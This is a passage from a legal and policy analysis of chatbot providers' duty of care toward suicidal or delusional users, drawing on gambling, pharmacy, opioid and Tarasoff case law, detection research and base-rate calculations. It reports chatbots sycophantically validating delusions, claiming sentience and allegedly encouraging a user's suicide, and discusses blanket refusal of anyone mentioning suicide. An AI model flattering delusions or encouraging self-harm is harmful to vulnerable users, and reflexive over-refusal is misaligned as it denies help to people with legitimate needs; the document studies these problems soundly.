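The duties above are owed to a regulator. English and Australian judges have been much less willing to help gamblers who sue for their losses.

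Graham Calvert lost about £2 million in the second half of 2006 betting with William Hill, a British bookmaker. He had asked the company to bar him, and it had agreed but failed to do so. WLR Daily's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008) records the High Court's ruling that the bookmaker wasn't liable merely because it knew he was a problem gambler. But once it had promised to bar him, it had to take reasonable care to keep the promise. Olswang's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* explains that Calvert still lost the case because the judge found he would have ruined himself anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed that he would probably have placed ruinous bets with other bookmakers, according to WLR Daily.

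That reasoning would carry over to chatbots only in part. A provider that lets users name a trusted contact, and then fails to alert that person as promised, would be in much the same position as William Hill. But the argument that the user would have found another chatbot would be weaker, because a suicidal crisis can pass and a delay of a few hours may prevent a death, whereas a gambler can lose the same money at a rival bookmaker.

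In a later case, a Mr Gibson sued the betting exchange Betfair after losing about £1.48 million over ten years. CMS's *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair* reports that the court again rejected a general duty of care. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) concludes from the case that operators have to intervene only if they know or should know that a customer is a problem gambler. This exception matters in practice because the signs are often in the company's own records.

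Harry Kakavas turned over $1.479 billion at baccarat in a Melbourne casino between June 2005 and August 2006. He claimed that the casino had acted unconscionably, which in Australian law roughly means exploiting a person's special weakness. The High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed his appeal in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013). According to the High Court's summary, the lower court had reasoned that these were standard wagers, in which the casino had no greater advantage over Kakavas than over any other gambler. The lower court had also held that constructive knowledge did not apply. *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2013), a note in the Melbourne University Law Review, questions whether a doctrine meant to protect vulnerable people should cover only naked exploitation.

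The point about standard wagers is weaker for chatbots, because a sycophantic model's replies, unlike the odds at baccarat, change with the user's state.

### Pharmacy: information, patterns and refusal

American courts once treated pharmacists as little more than suppliers who filled whatever doctors prescribed. Four cases show how some states have moved away from that view.

In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a Pennsylvania woman was prescribed a headache drug with instructions to take a dose every four hours but no stated maximum. She took dozens and suffered toxic effects. The court held that a pharmacist who receives inadequate instructions must make sure the patient understands them or contact the doctor. The jury assigned 65% of the fault to the pharmacy.

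*Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002) concerned a customer in Illinois whose allergy to aspirin and similar painkillers was on the pharmacy's computer. When she brought in a prescription for one of those painkillers, the computer flagged the conflict, but the pharmacist overrode the alert and she had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court recognised a narrow duty to warn the patient or the doctor when the pharmacy already holds such information. The court considered the burden minimal because a phone call would have been enough.

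*Happel* is relevant to whether a classifier's flag counts as knowledge, but it doesn't settle the question, because the pharmacist saw the alert and dismissed it, and the alert was based on a recorded allergy rather than an estimate.

Some risks show up only over time. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it unreasonably faster than prescribed, until the doctor gives explicit directions. A single early refill may mean nothing, but a fifth in two months strongly suggests a problem. The comparison with dependence on a chatbot is strongest for providers that keep a memory of past conversations, since they already have the equivalent of the refill record.

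In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), Massachusetts's highest court upheld a $357,000 verdict against a pharmacy that gave a customer a short list of side effects but left out a serious one. The court reasoned that the customer could fairly take the list to be complete. If the pharmacy had given no list, it probably would have had no such duty, so the decision gives a cautious pharmacy some reason to say less. A chatbot provider can't say less as easily, because its product is answering questions. If a user mentions one medicine and asks about adding another, a reply that calls the mixture dangerous but still suggests an amount is arguably worse than no reply, because it makes the risk sound manageable.

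Together, the four cases resemble harm reduction, a public health approach that tries to make risky behaviour safer without requiring people to stop before they get help. On this reading, a provider should warn based on what it already knows, notice patterns, finish any explanation it starts, and refuse only what is clearly dangerous.

The courts never used the term, and the reading fits some of the cases better than others. In *Happel* and *Cottam*, the patient needed more information, whereas in *Hooks* the pharmacist had to stop supplying the drug. A pharmacist in doubt can also call the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can make the decision, but most chatbot users have no such person whom the chatbot could consult.

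### What happened when opioid controls tightened

In the 2010s, American regulators and courts put heavy pressure on doctors and pharmacies to supply fewer opioids because the drugs were causing many deaths. But some patients who needed treatment could no longer get it.

Lagisetty and colleagues (2019), in *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*, phoned 194 clinics in Michigan on behalf of invented patients who took opioids for long-term pain. About 41% said they would not accept such a patient, though they knew very little about the person apart from the drug. Kazerouni and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacy-related buprenorphine access barriers*, found similar refusals when they called pharmacies in counties with many overdose deaths. One in five said they would not dispense buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction and lowers the risk of overdose.

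Neither study made the same calls before controls tightened, so neither can show how much of the refusal came from the new pressure. Some pharmacies may have refused because they had trouble getting stock. Better evidence of over-correction comes from Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who wrote the federal guideline on prescribing opioids. In *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* (2019), they warned that others had turned its suggested doses into rigid limits and had cut patients off abruptly, which the guideline did not recommend.

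Chatbot providers would face the same temptation, because refusing everyone who mentions suicide costs less than judging each case carefully. Blanket refusal would put a bereaved parent or a nurse with a professional question in the position of the Michigan patients. A duty that punishes only missed cases would make this worse, because providers would face no penalty for wrongful refusals.

### Psychotherapy: the duty to protect others

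Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued.

In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The duty therefore extends to constructive knowledge, meaning danger that a therapist should have recognized but did not. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Therapists there now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police, which gives them a fairly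 clear way to comply.

Other states followed to varying degrees. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect and 17 that permit therapists to break confidentiality without requiring it. Four have no such duty in any form. Some courts require a close connection between the danger and a particular victim, while others require only that the harm was foreseeable. The discussion of existing law below covers whether the principle applies to AI companies.

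A duty to warn could backfire. Patients who know their therapist may report them might hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and therapists might avoid patients who seem dangerous. Any of these would leave therapists fewer chances to talk someone out of violence.

The economist Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States had adopted their laws at different times and in different forms, so he could compare changes in homicide rates in states that adopted a mandatory duty with changes elsewhere. He controlled for fixed differences between states and for national trends. He estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%.

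The result is striking but hard to believe at face value. Edwards used homicide rates for whole states, which can't show whether the killers had ever seen a therapist or why they had stopped. People in therapy probably commit only a small share of homicides. If that share were one in twenty, for example, the laws would have had to double the number of homicides by people in therapy to raise the total by 5%. States also chose when to adopt these laws, and other changes at the same time may have affected violence. The study gives good reason to doubt that mandatory warnings save lives on balance, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many deaths they cause.

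The worry that reporting will discourage people from confiding seems at least as serious for chatbots. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might tell someone. But users may know less about a provider's reporting policy than patients know about their therapist's, and the policy would then deter fewer of them, at least until a case made the news.

### The comparison

The table sets the five settings side by side. The entries for chatbots describe general assistants such as ChatGPT.

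| | Alcohol | Online gambling | Pharmacy | Psychotherapy | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How visible is the condition?** | Often obvious, though some drinkers hide it | Only through account activity and what the customer says | Clear if on record or in the refill pattern | Visible to a trained listener, but violence is hard to predict | A stated plan is clear; delusion and dependence often are not |
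| **Does refusal remove the hazard?** | It stops the drinking there, but the customer may still drive | Only at that company | It stops the supply, but may harm a dependent patient | No; the patient loses treatment | Sometimes, if the conversation is feeding the problem |
| **Did the provider help cause the condition?** | Usually | Often in part | Sometimes, through repeated supply | Rarely | Disputed; sycophancy may deepen a delusion |
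| **Who is harmed?** | The drinker and others, especially on the road | The customer and their family | Mainly the patient | The patient or a person they threaten | Mainly the user, sometimes others |
| **How many people does one provider serve?** | Up to hundreds a night | Often more than a million accounts | Thousands | Dozens | More than 900 million a week for ChatGPT |
| **Is the product speech?** | No | Mostly no | The drug is not, but the advice is | Yes | Yes in the everyday sense; its legal status is disputed |

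Of the three fields, gambling is the most like AI assistants in its scale and in its use of customer records to detect harm. Its graded responses would transfer well, as would the requirement to stop enticing customers who show strong signs of harm. The British rules are weaker evidence that monitoring works, because the regulator has counted millions of interactions with customers but has not measured their effects.

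Pharmacy is the best guide to what a provider should know and do. A duty to act on information already in the conversation is narrower than a duty to investigate. A pharmacist can also refuse one drug while continuing to look after the patient, which is effectively modulated service.

Dram-shop law gives less guidance on how to respond, but it shows how visible signs can trigger a duty. It also offers the Texas idea that a company loses its safe harbour if it encourages the conduct its policies forbid. Therapy is the best model for threats against other people but a poor one for everything else, because a therapist has professional training, a small caseload and a patient who has agreed to treatment. Courts could hardly expect an AI company to exercise the same judgement about hundreds of millions of users it doesn't know.

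### When the chatbot is the only listener

A bartender who refuses to serve a drinker stops the drinking, at least in that bar, but closing an AI account may remove the only place a user talks about their problems, as it would have for the woman who confided only in ChatGPT. If her situation is typical, a duty to refuse service would do the most harm to the users who most need protection.

The contrast holds, but refusing service in a bar does not reliably protect the customer. A car hit Menow after the hotel turned him out, and Scott rode off and died after the licensee stopped serving him. The courts thought Calvert would have gone to another bookmaker if refused. Refusal protects a drunk customer mainly when somebody also gets him home, and an AI provider that closes an account usually has nobody to give the user similar help.

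A chatbot is not always a helpful listener, either. Lior describes a suit against Google over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot encouraged him to take his own life so that he and the chatbot could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. If those allegations are true, the conversation itself was dangerous, and ending it would have been more like taking away a drink than hanging up on a caller in distress.

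A provider will often be unsure which kind of conversation a user is having. It can still decline to help with a plan or endorse a delusion while continuing the conversation. A bartender's only equivalent is perhaps to serve water instead of alcohol. The loss of a listener is therefore a strong argument against a general duty to refuse, but a weak one against a duty to modulate. It also suggests that, even when a conversation seems to be doing harm, a provider should try to connect the user with a person before cutting off service.

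This depends on whether the provider can change how the model behaves, which is uncertain given the problems with long conversations and sycophancy described earlier. If a more cautious model still agrees that the user is invincible, continuing the conversation does not help, and the provider would do better to end it.

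## How distress and delusion show in conversations and how they are detected

A provider has to notice that something is wrong before it can change or end a conversation, and it can use only text and account records to do so. Some users say outright that they want to die. Others move over several weeks from asking about physics to believing they have discovered faster-than-light travel, and no single message marks the change.

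*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model known for sycophancy. The study shows what signs of distress and delusion look like in conversation, but it can't show how common they are in general because these people aren't typical users.

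### Signs in the text

Explicit statements of intent are the easiest sign to detect, but users in serious trouble may make very few of them. Across all the logs, Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages expressing a user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, while 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking. One user believed that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, declared love for the chatbot, wrote about killing the company's employees, and died by suicide while messaging. A system that searched only for suicidal statements could have missed most of those signs.

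Hints are harder to detect because they depend on context. A question about who could look after a dog may come from someone planning a holiday, but it is alarming from someone who wrote the day before that their family would be better off without them.

Delusional beliefs often take the longest to show. The most common themes in the logs were pseudoscientific discoveries and AI sentience, each of which appeared in 9 of the 19 users' conversations. Six users performed rituals, four felt they had supernatural powers and three felt watched. The chatbots often helped grandiose beliefs grow. A user would suggest an idea, and the chatbot would restate it, extend it and call it important. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

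A provider can therefore look for warning signs in its own model's replies. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and in all but one of the logs. By counting such replies, a provider could detect that a conversation had gone wrong without judging the user's mental state. This test is less intrusive and probably easier, since the provider knows that its model isn't supposed to claim to be sentient.

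Withdrawal from other people and long hours of use show mainly across sessions. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in treatment for psychosis who went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His parents noticed that he was becoming secretive. A provider could have seen how long he used the chatbot, but not how he changed at home. Time of day is also a weak sign, because a user who writes through three nights in a row may be manic or may be a nurse on night shifts.

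| Sign | Where it appears | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated wish or plan to die | One message | Fiction, song lyrics, worry about a friend |
| Indirect hint | A message read with earlier ones | An ordinary practical question |
| Grandiose belief | Usually many messages | Ambition, religion, a game |
| Persecutory belief | Sometimes one message, often many | Real stalking or harassment |
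| Withdrawal from people | Several sessions | A move, a break-up, a busy month |
| Long or night-time use | Account records | Shift work, a deadline, insomnia |

### How a detection system works

Moore and colleagues published the tool they used to search the logs. They built it to describe conversations rather than to protect users, but a provider's system might follow similar steps.

The researchers first used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to score each message. They gave it the message, the three messages before it and a description of a sign such as suicidal thoughts, and it returned a score from 0 (no match) to 10 (a perfect match). They used 28 such descriptions, some for users' messages and some for the chatbot's.

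Three earlier messages may be enough to show that "I'm doing it tonight" refers to a job application, but they can't show that the user held quite different beliefs a month ago. A system meant to catch slow changes also has to combine scores over a whole conversation, or over several.

Suppose a classifier scores each message between 0 and 1 for signs of distress or delusion. The simplest way to combine the scores is to keep the highest, which works for explicit statements because one is enough to flag a user. But this rule misses a user whose messages all score 0.3. Adding up the scores would catch that user, but it would also flag anyone who chatted for long enough.

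One compromise is to let old scores fade by multiplying the running total by, say, 0.9 before adding each new score. A steady stream of messages scoring 0.3 then pushes the total towards 3, and it passes 2 at the eleventh message. Ordinary messages scoring 0.05 never push it above 0.5. A single explicit message scoring 0.95 wouldn't reach 2, so the system would need both rules. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's public descriptions of their systems don't include the real ones.

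Moore and colleagues then set the threshold for a match at a score of 7 for most signs and 9 for those concerning harm. Two of them read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide flags (85%) but only 82 of the 133 violence flags (62%). Because they checked only flagged messages, their check can't show how many the model missed.

The researchers also tested the tool on 560 examples covering all 28 signs, and it matched the human raters' majority judgment 77.9% of the time. Some of the disagreement arises because the task is difficult, since the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than the tool agreed with them.

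A simpler detector, the DelusionScore from *AI Psychosis*, looks more accurate. It converts text into a list of numbers and calculates the probability that the text is delusion-related. In a test on Reddit posts, 94% of the posts it flagged were labelled delusion-related, and it flagged 88% of the posts with that label.

However, each post's label came from the forum it appeared in. Posts from forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences counted as delusion-related, and posts from forums about subjects like cooking and engineering did not. When two people read 100 of the posts, their judgements matched the labels only 80% of the time. The classifier may partly have learnt to recognise a topic, in which case it would also flag a woman asking how to help her paranoid brother. Half of the posts used to build it were also delusion-related, but the share in ordinary use is tiny,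 which makes a flag much less reliable, as the next section explains.

The last step is review by a person or another model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that uses both automated systems and trained reviewers before the company may notify someone the user has nominated. Human reviewers can weigh context that a score omits, but they are slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group at OpenAI could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

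### What the companies have published

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators in early 2025 were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

By October 2025, OpenAI had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of each kind of distress and how the model should respond. The one for mental health covers psychosis, mania and milder signs such as isolated delusions. These definitions largely determine what the system detects. A taxonomy that counts every odd belief as a sign will produce far more flags than one limited to emergencies.

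The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 address signs spread across separate chats. In tests on difficult cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

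OpenAI also rated the summaries, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good but leaves room for mistakes, which can affect later conversations. For example, a user whose crime novel was recorded as a real threat might get guarded answers for some time without knowing why. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

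According to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the company designed its classifier to flag users who want help for someone else, as well as fiction. Flagging this broadly makes sense when the result is a banner with helpline details, because an unnecessary banner does little harm. It would make much less sense if a flag led to a suspended account. When a report about a user comes from outside the automated system, such as from another person, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the danger is.

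Anthropic's public descriptions don't mention a similar classifier for delusion. Instead, Anthropic tests how its models respond by having one Claude model play a user over dozens of exchanges and another grade the replies. The Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on encouragement of delusion than an earlier model, Opus 4.1, but this relative improvement doesn't show how often they still encourage a delusion.

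The complaint against Google over Jonathan Gavalas's death alleges that the company's systems flagged one account 38 times. That would be much stronger evidence than 38 flags on different accounts, but only if the provider adds them up.

Most of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish measure how the model replies rather than how well distress or delusion is detected. OpenAI's October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent normal use.

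Detecting distress also doesn't guarantee a good reply. *Lost in Delusion* found that language models recognised distress about equally often whether or not the user was delusional, but the weaker models were up to 4.5 times less likely to refer delusional users for help than other users.

A court or regulator would want to know what share of a detection system's flags are correct and what share of real cases it catches. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their systems give neither figure.

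### How common the signs are

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates, quoted earlier, are shares of users in a given week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.03% contained signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's figure for messages about suicide includes implicit hints, but its figure of 0.15% of weekly users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent. The share of users would presumably have been higher if OpenAI had also counted those who only hinted at suicidal thoughts.

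These estimates depend on OpenAI's definitions and on how well its system applies them. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the estimates might change materially. Because the signs are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot, and catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false positives. A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year, because the users counted may be the same each week or different.

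Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, add that a flag is not a diagnosis of psychosis, and that the figures don't show whether the distress began before or after the person started using a chatbot. The 630,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania can't all be counted as people ChatGPT has made ill, since some were surely ill already and others may not be ill at all.

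Medical records provide a separate but much narrower measure. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, drew on the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the records of those diagnosed with psychotic disorders for AI-related words, then read the notes. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total.

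This is probably an undercount, because a case could appear only if the patient sought care, chatbots came up, and the clinician wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues say their figure agrees with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, but the resemblance means little because they counted patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users and messages in a much larger population.

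### Why early delusion is hard to recognise

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. One message can show that a belief is strange, but not that it is fixed. Someone has to challenge the belief to find that out, and a sycophantic chatbot often won't. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots sometimes explained away the conflicting evidence themselves. A reviewer may therefore read thousands of messages without finding the most informative kind of exchange, in which the user responds to a challenge.

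Clinicians can question a patient directly, check whether they are sleeping and talk to their family, but may still be unsure what is wrong. Among the 28 patients at Vanderbilt, the most common diagnosis was unspecified psychosis, meaning clinicians recorded psychosis without naming a more specific disorder.

Recognising delusion from text alone is harder still. In *Lost in Delusion*, two raters with training in clinical psychology read messages from simulated users and judged how distressed each user was and whether the message was delusional. Their judgements matched the researchers' intentions well for distress (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement) but only moderately for delusion (0.57). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because distress had several levels and delusion was a yes-or-no question. The simulated users also didn't always express the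 delusion they were supposed to have, which may explain some of the mismatch. Real users in the early stages of a delusion would probably be harder to judge, because they aren't following a script.

Early delusion can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary behaviour. Brosnahan and Lipińska describe a continuum from harmlessly treating a chatbot as a person, through real uncertainty about what it is, to rare cases of clinical delusion. Many people thank a chatbot or give it a name, and a detection threshold set near the harmless end of the continuum would flag them too.

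Fiction is the most obvious source of confusion. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish role play from sincere statements, and it still made mistakes. Excluding fiction wouldn't solve the problem, because role play and belief can mix. One user in the study repeatedly engaged in sexual role play with a chatbot and also took part in a ritual to preserve its personality. The chatbot told the user that they had built a form of consciousness.

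Religious delusions are also hard to detect, because a belief in spirits or prophecy may be delusional in one person and normal in another person's community. One user in the logs tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet, as some founders of real churches have done. Psychiatrists usually ask whether other people in a patient's community share the belief, but a classifier has data from only one member of that community.

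Jokes can cause a detector to raise false alarms or to miss real distress. "This spreadsheet makes me want to die" is usually a complaint about a spreadsheet. But people in distress also joke, and the coding scheme behind *Lost in Delusion* includes humour among the ways people express mild distress. A detector that ignored every joke would miss some people in distress.

Detectors also make errors with euphemisms and with languages other than English. Moore and colleagues warn that a user may avoid the word "suicide". They excluded non-English logs, so their accuracy figures apply only to English. A detector that works well in English may miss a Portuguese idiom for dying or mistake a common Arabic exaggeration for a threat. If a duty of care required only that providers use the same software everywhere, speakers of less well-tested languages would probably get less protection and more false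 alarms.

### Whether chatbots make delusions worse

Case reports give the most detail, but they often can't rule out another cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a British emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and cold symptoms. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives, suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and a racing heart, and doctors looked extensively for a physical illness.

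*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed substance use. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. The psychosis of the 19-year-old described above seems to have begun before the evenings alone with the chatbot.

In each case the chatbot may have strengthened a delusion without causing the illness. That could be enough to create a duty of care. A bar can be liable for serving a man who arrived drunk, regardless of whether it made him an alcoholic.

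The Vanderbilt records show a similar pattern. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and brought on new ones in only 3. In another 6, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. This may be because people are especially vulnerable when psychosis is beginning, or because clinicians ask new patients more questions about what happened beforehand.

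Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, though that period covers only a little over half of the study period. The increase could be due to GPT-4o's sycophancy, growth in the number of people using chatbots, or clinicians' growing awareness of the problem. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause.

Studies of heavy use have a similar weakness. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes research by OpenAI and an MIT laboratory in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. Heavy use may harm people, but lonely or unwell people may also use chatbots more. In the logs studied by Moore and colleagues, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The romance may have kept users talking, or users who were already absorbed may have been more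 likely to express romantic interest.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that AI psychosis results from a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interacting with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. This is plausible and fits the case reports, but it is a hypothesis.

Simulations let researchers control conditions that they can't control in observational studies. *AI Psychosis* used a language model to simulate people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about psychosis-like experiences, giving it five posts from each person to imitate. It created a comparison group in the same way from people who posted about other subjects. Each simulated user then had a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models. Delusion-related language, measured by a DelusionScore, increased over the conversation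 in the first group but stayed level or declined in the comparison group. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot adjusted its replies to the user's current score.

The result shows that such conversations can be self-reinforcing, at least when both sides are language models, but not that a real person would have reacted the same way. The simulated users might also have drifted regardless of who they were talking to, because a model told to imitate someone's style may exaggerate it over time. Having the same simulated users talk to a simulated friend would have helped to test this.

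*Lost in Delusion* uses a stronger design to study a narrower question. It uses 30 fictional people based on features of 40 real cases, with three themes: dependence on an AI, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and spiritual revelation. Each person appeared in matched 16-turn conversations, once distressed and delusional and once only distressed, so any large difference in the replies should come from the delusion.

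The results varied widely between models. When users were delusional, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 validated the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%. The study is good evidence that delusional users cause some models to respond worse, but it included no real users, so it can't measure how those responses affect people.

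The good results for Claude and GPT-5.5 suggest that providers can avoid much of this behaviour. But 16 turns are too few to test whether safeguards weaken in long conversations, as described earlier, and some users in the real logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months.

Researchers can't ethically assign people prone to psychosis to a flattering chatbot. They could, however, test a safeguard by giving it to some randomly chosen users earlier than others and comparing how the two groups fared. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. With dated transcripts from before the trouble began, researchers could at least check whether the user or the chatbot first raised the delusional idea.

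## False positives, missed cases and where to set the threshold

Before acting on a flag, a provider needs to know how often its flags are right. That depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of vulnerable users it flags) and specificity (the share of other users it doesn't flag). It also depends, often more heavily, on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are vulnerable.

Together these give the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged users who really are vulnerable. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability:

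PPV = TP / (TP + FP), where

TP (correct flags) = sensitivity × base rate

FP (false positives) = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

### A worked example

OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Suppose that 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These two accuracy figures are illustrative.

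Of 1 billion users, 1.5 million would be vulnerable. The detector would flag 1.35 million of them and miss 150,000. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998.5 million, or about 10 million people who were not planning suicide. Only about 12% of the people it flagged would be vulnerable.

The table repeats the calculation for a better detector, a rarer condition, and a bar where one customer in ten is drunk. Sensitivity is 90% throughout.

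| Setting | Base rate | Specificity | Correct flags | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, suicidal planning | 0.15% | 99% | 1.35 million | 10 million | 12% |
| Chatbot, suicidal planning | 0.15% | 99.9% | 1.35 million | 1 million | 57% |
| Chatbot, psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 99% | 630,000 | 10 million | 6% |
| Bar with 1,000 customers | 10% | 99% | 90 | 9 | 91% |

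The bartender in the last row is no better at detection than the software in the first, but his judgements are usually right because so many of his customers are drunk. Better sensitivity would hardly help the chatbot provider, because even if its detector caught every case, only 13% of its flags would be correct. To make the flags reliable, the provider has to reduce false positives.

Published accuracy figures can mislead when suicide is more common in the test data than in actual use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide, and 87.5% of the filter's suicide flags were right. But roughly one in seven test examples concerned suicide. At a base rate of 0.15%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 6% of the filter's suicide flags would be right.

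*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from real use of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had rated them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The software had flagged all six, plus five others, so 55% of its flags were right. With only six cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Ash's base rate of 1% is several times higher than ChatGPT's, as one would expect of a mental health service. At a base rate of 0.15%, with the same accuracy, about 15% of flags would be right.

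### What "visible" can mean at this scale

If a court treated every flag as constructive knowledge, the provider in the first row would be treated as knowing each week that 11 million people were in danger, when about 10 million of them were not. It could respond to all of them only with cheap, automated measures.

A jury in a suicide case reads one transcript knowing how it ended, which makes the warning signs look unmistakable. It doesn't read the similar transcripts from novelists, worried friends and people who felt better in the morning. It would be fairer to judge how likely the danger was from the information the provider had at the time. In some conversations the danger was very likely, because the user described a plan repeatedly and in earnest. A single flag from a classifier is much weaker evidence.

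Even this fairly good detector misses 150,000 people a week, so a rule that made the provider liable for every miss would require more than reasonable care. A court could instead ask whether the provider chose its detector and threshold sensibly, given their error rates.

### The threshold rule

How sure a provider should be before it acts depends on what it is going to do. Let p be the probability that a user is truly vulnerable. C1 is the net cost of acting wrongly, meaning how much worse off a user who is fine will be if the provider acts. C2 is the net cost of failing to act, meaning how much worse off a vulnerable user will be if it doesn't. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1 and the expected cost of not acting is p × C2, so the provider should act when

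p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1,

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The rule comes from medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to the doctors Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same formula and point out that judgments of how bad each error is are usually subjective, so two careful doctors can have different thresholds. The rule can also be used to infer from a person's threshold how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% but not if it were lower, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

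Invented values for C1 and C2 show how much the threshold can vary. A helpline banner slightly annoys a user who doesn't need it and occasionally helps a great deal, so let C1 be 1 and C2 be 100. The provider should then show the banner whenever p exceeds about 1%. Telling a relative is a serious intrusion if the flag is wrong but may save a life if it is right. If C1 is 50 and C2 is 200, the threshold is 20%. Closing an account takes a lot away from a user who is fine and may do little for one who isn't. If C1 is 200 and C2 is 50, the threshold is 80%.

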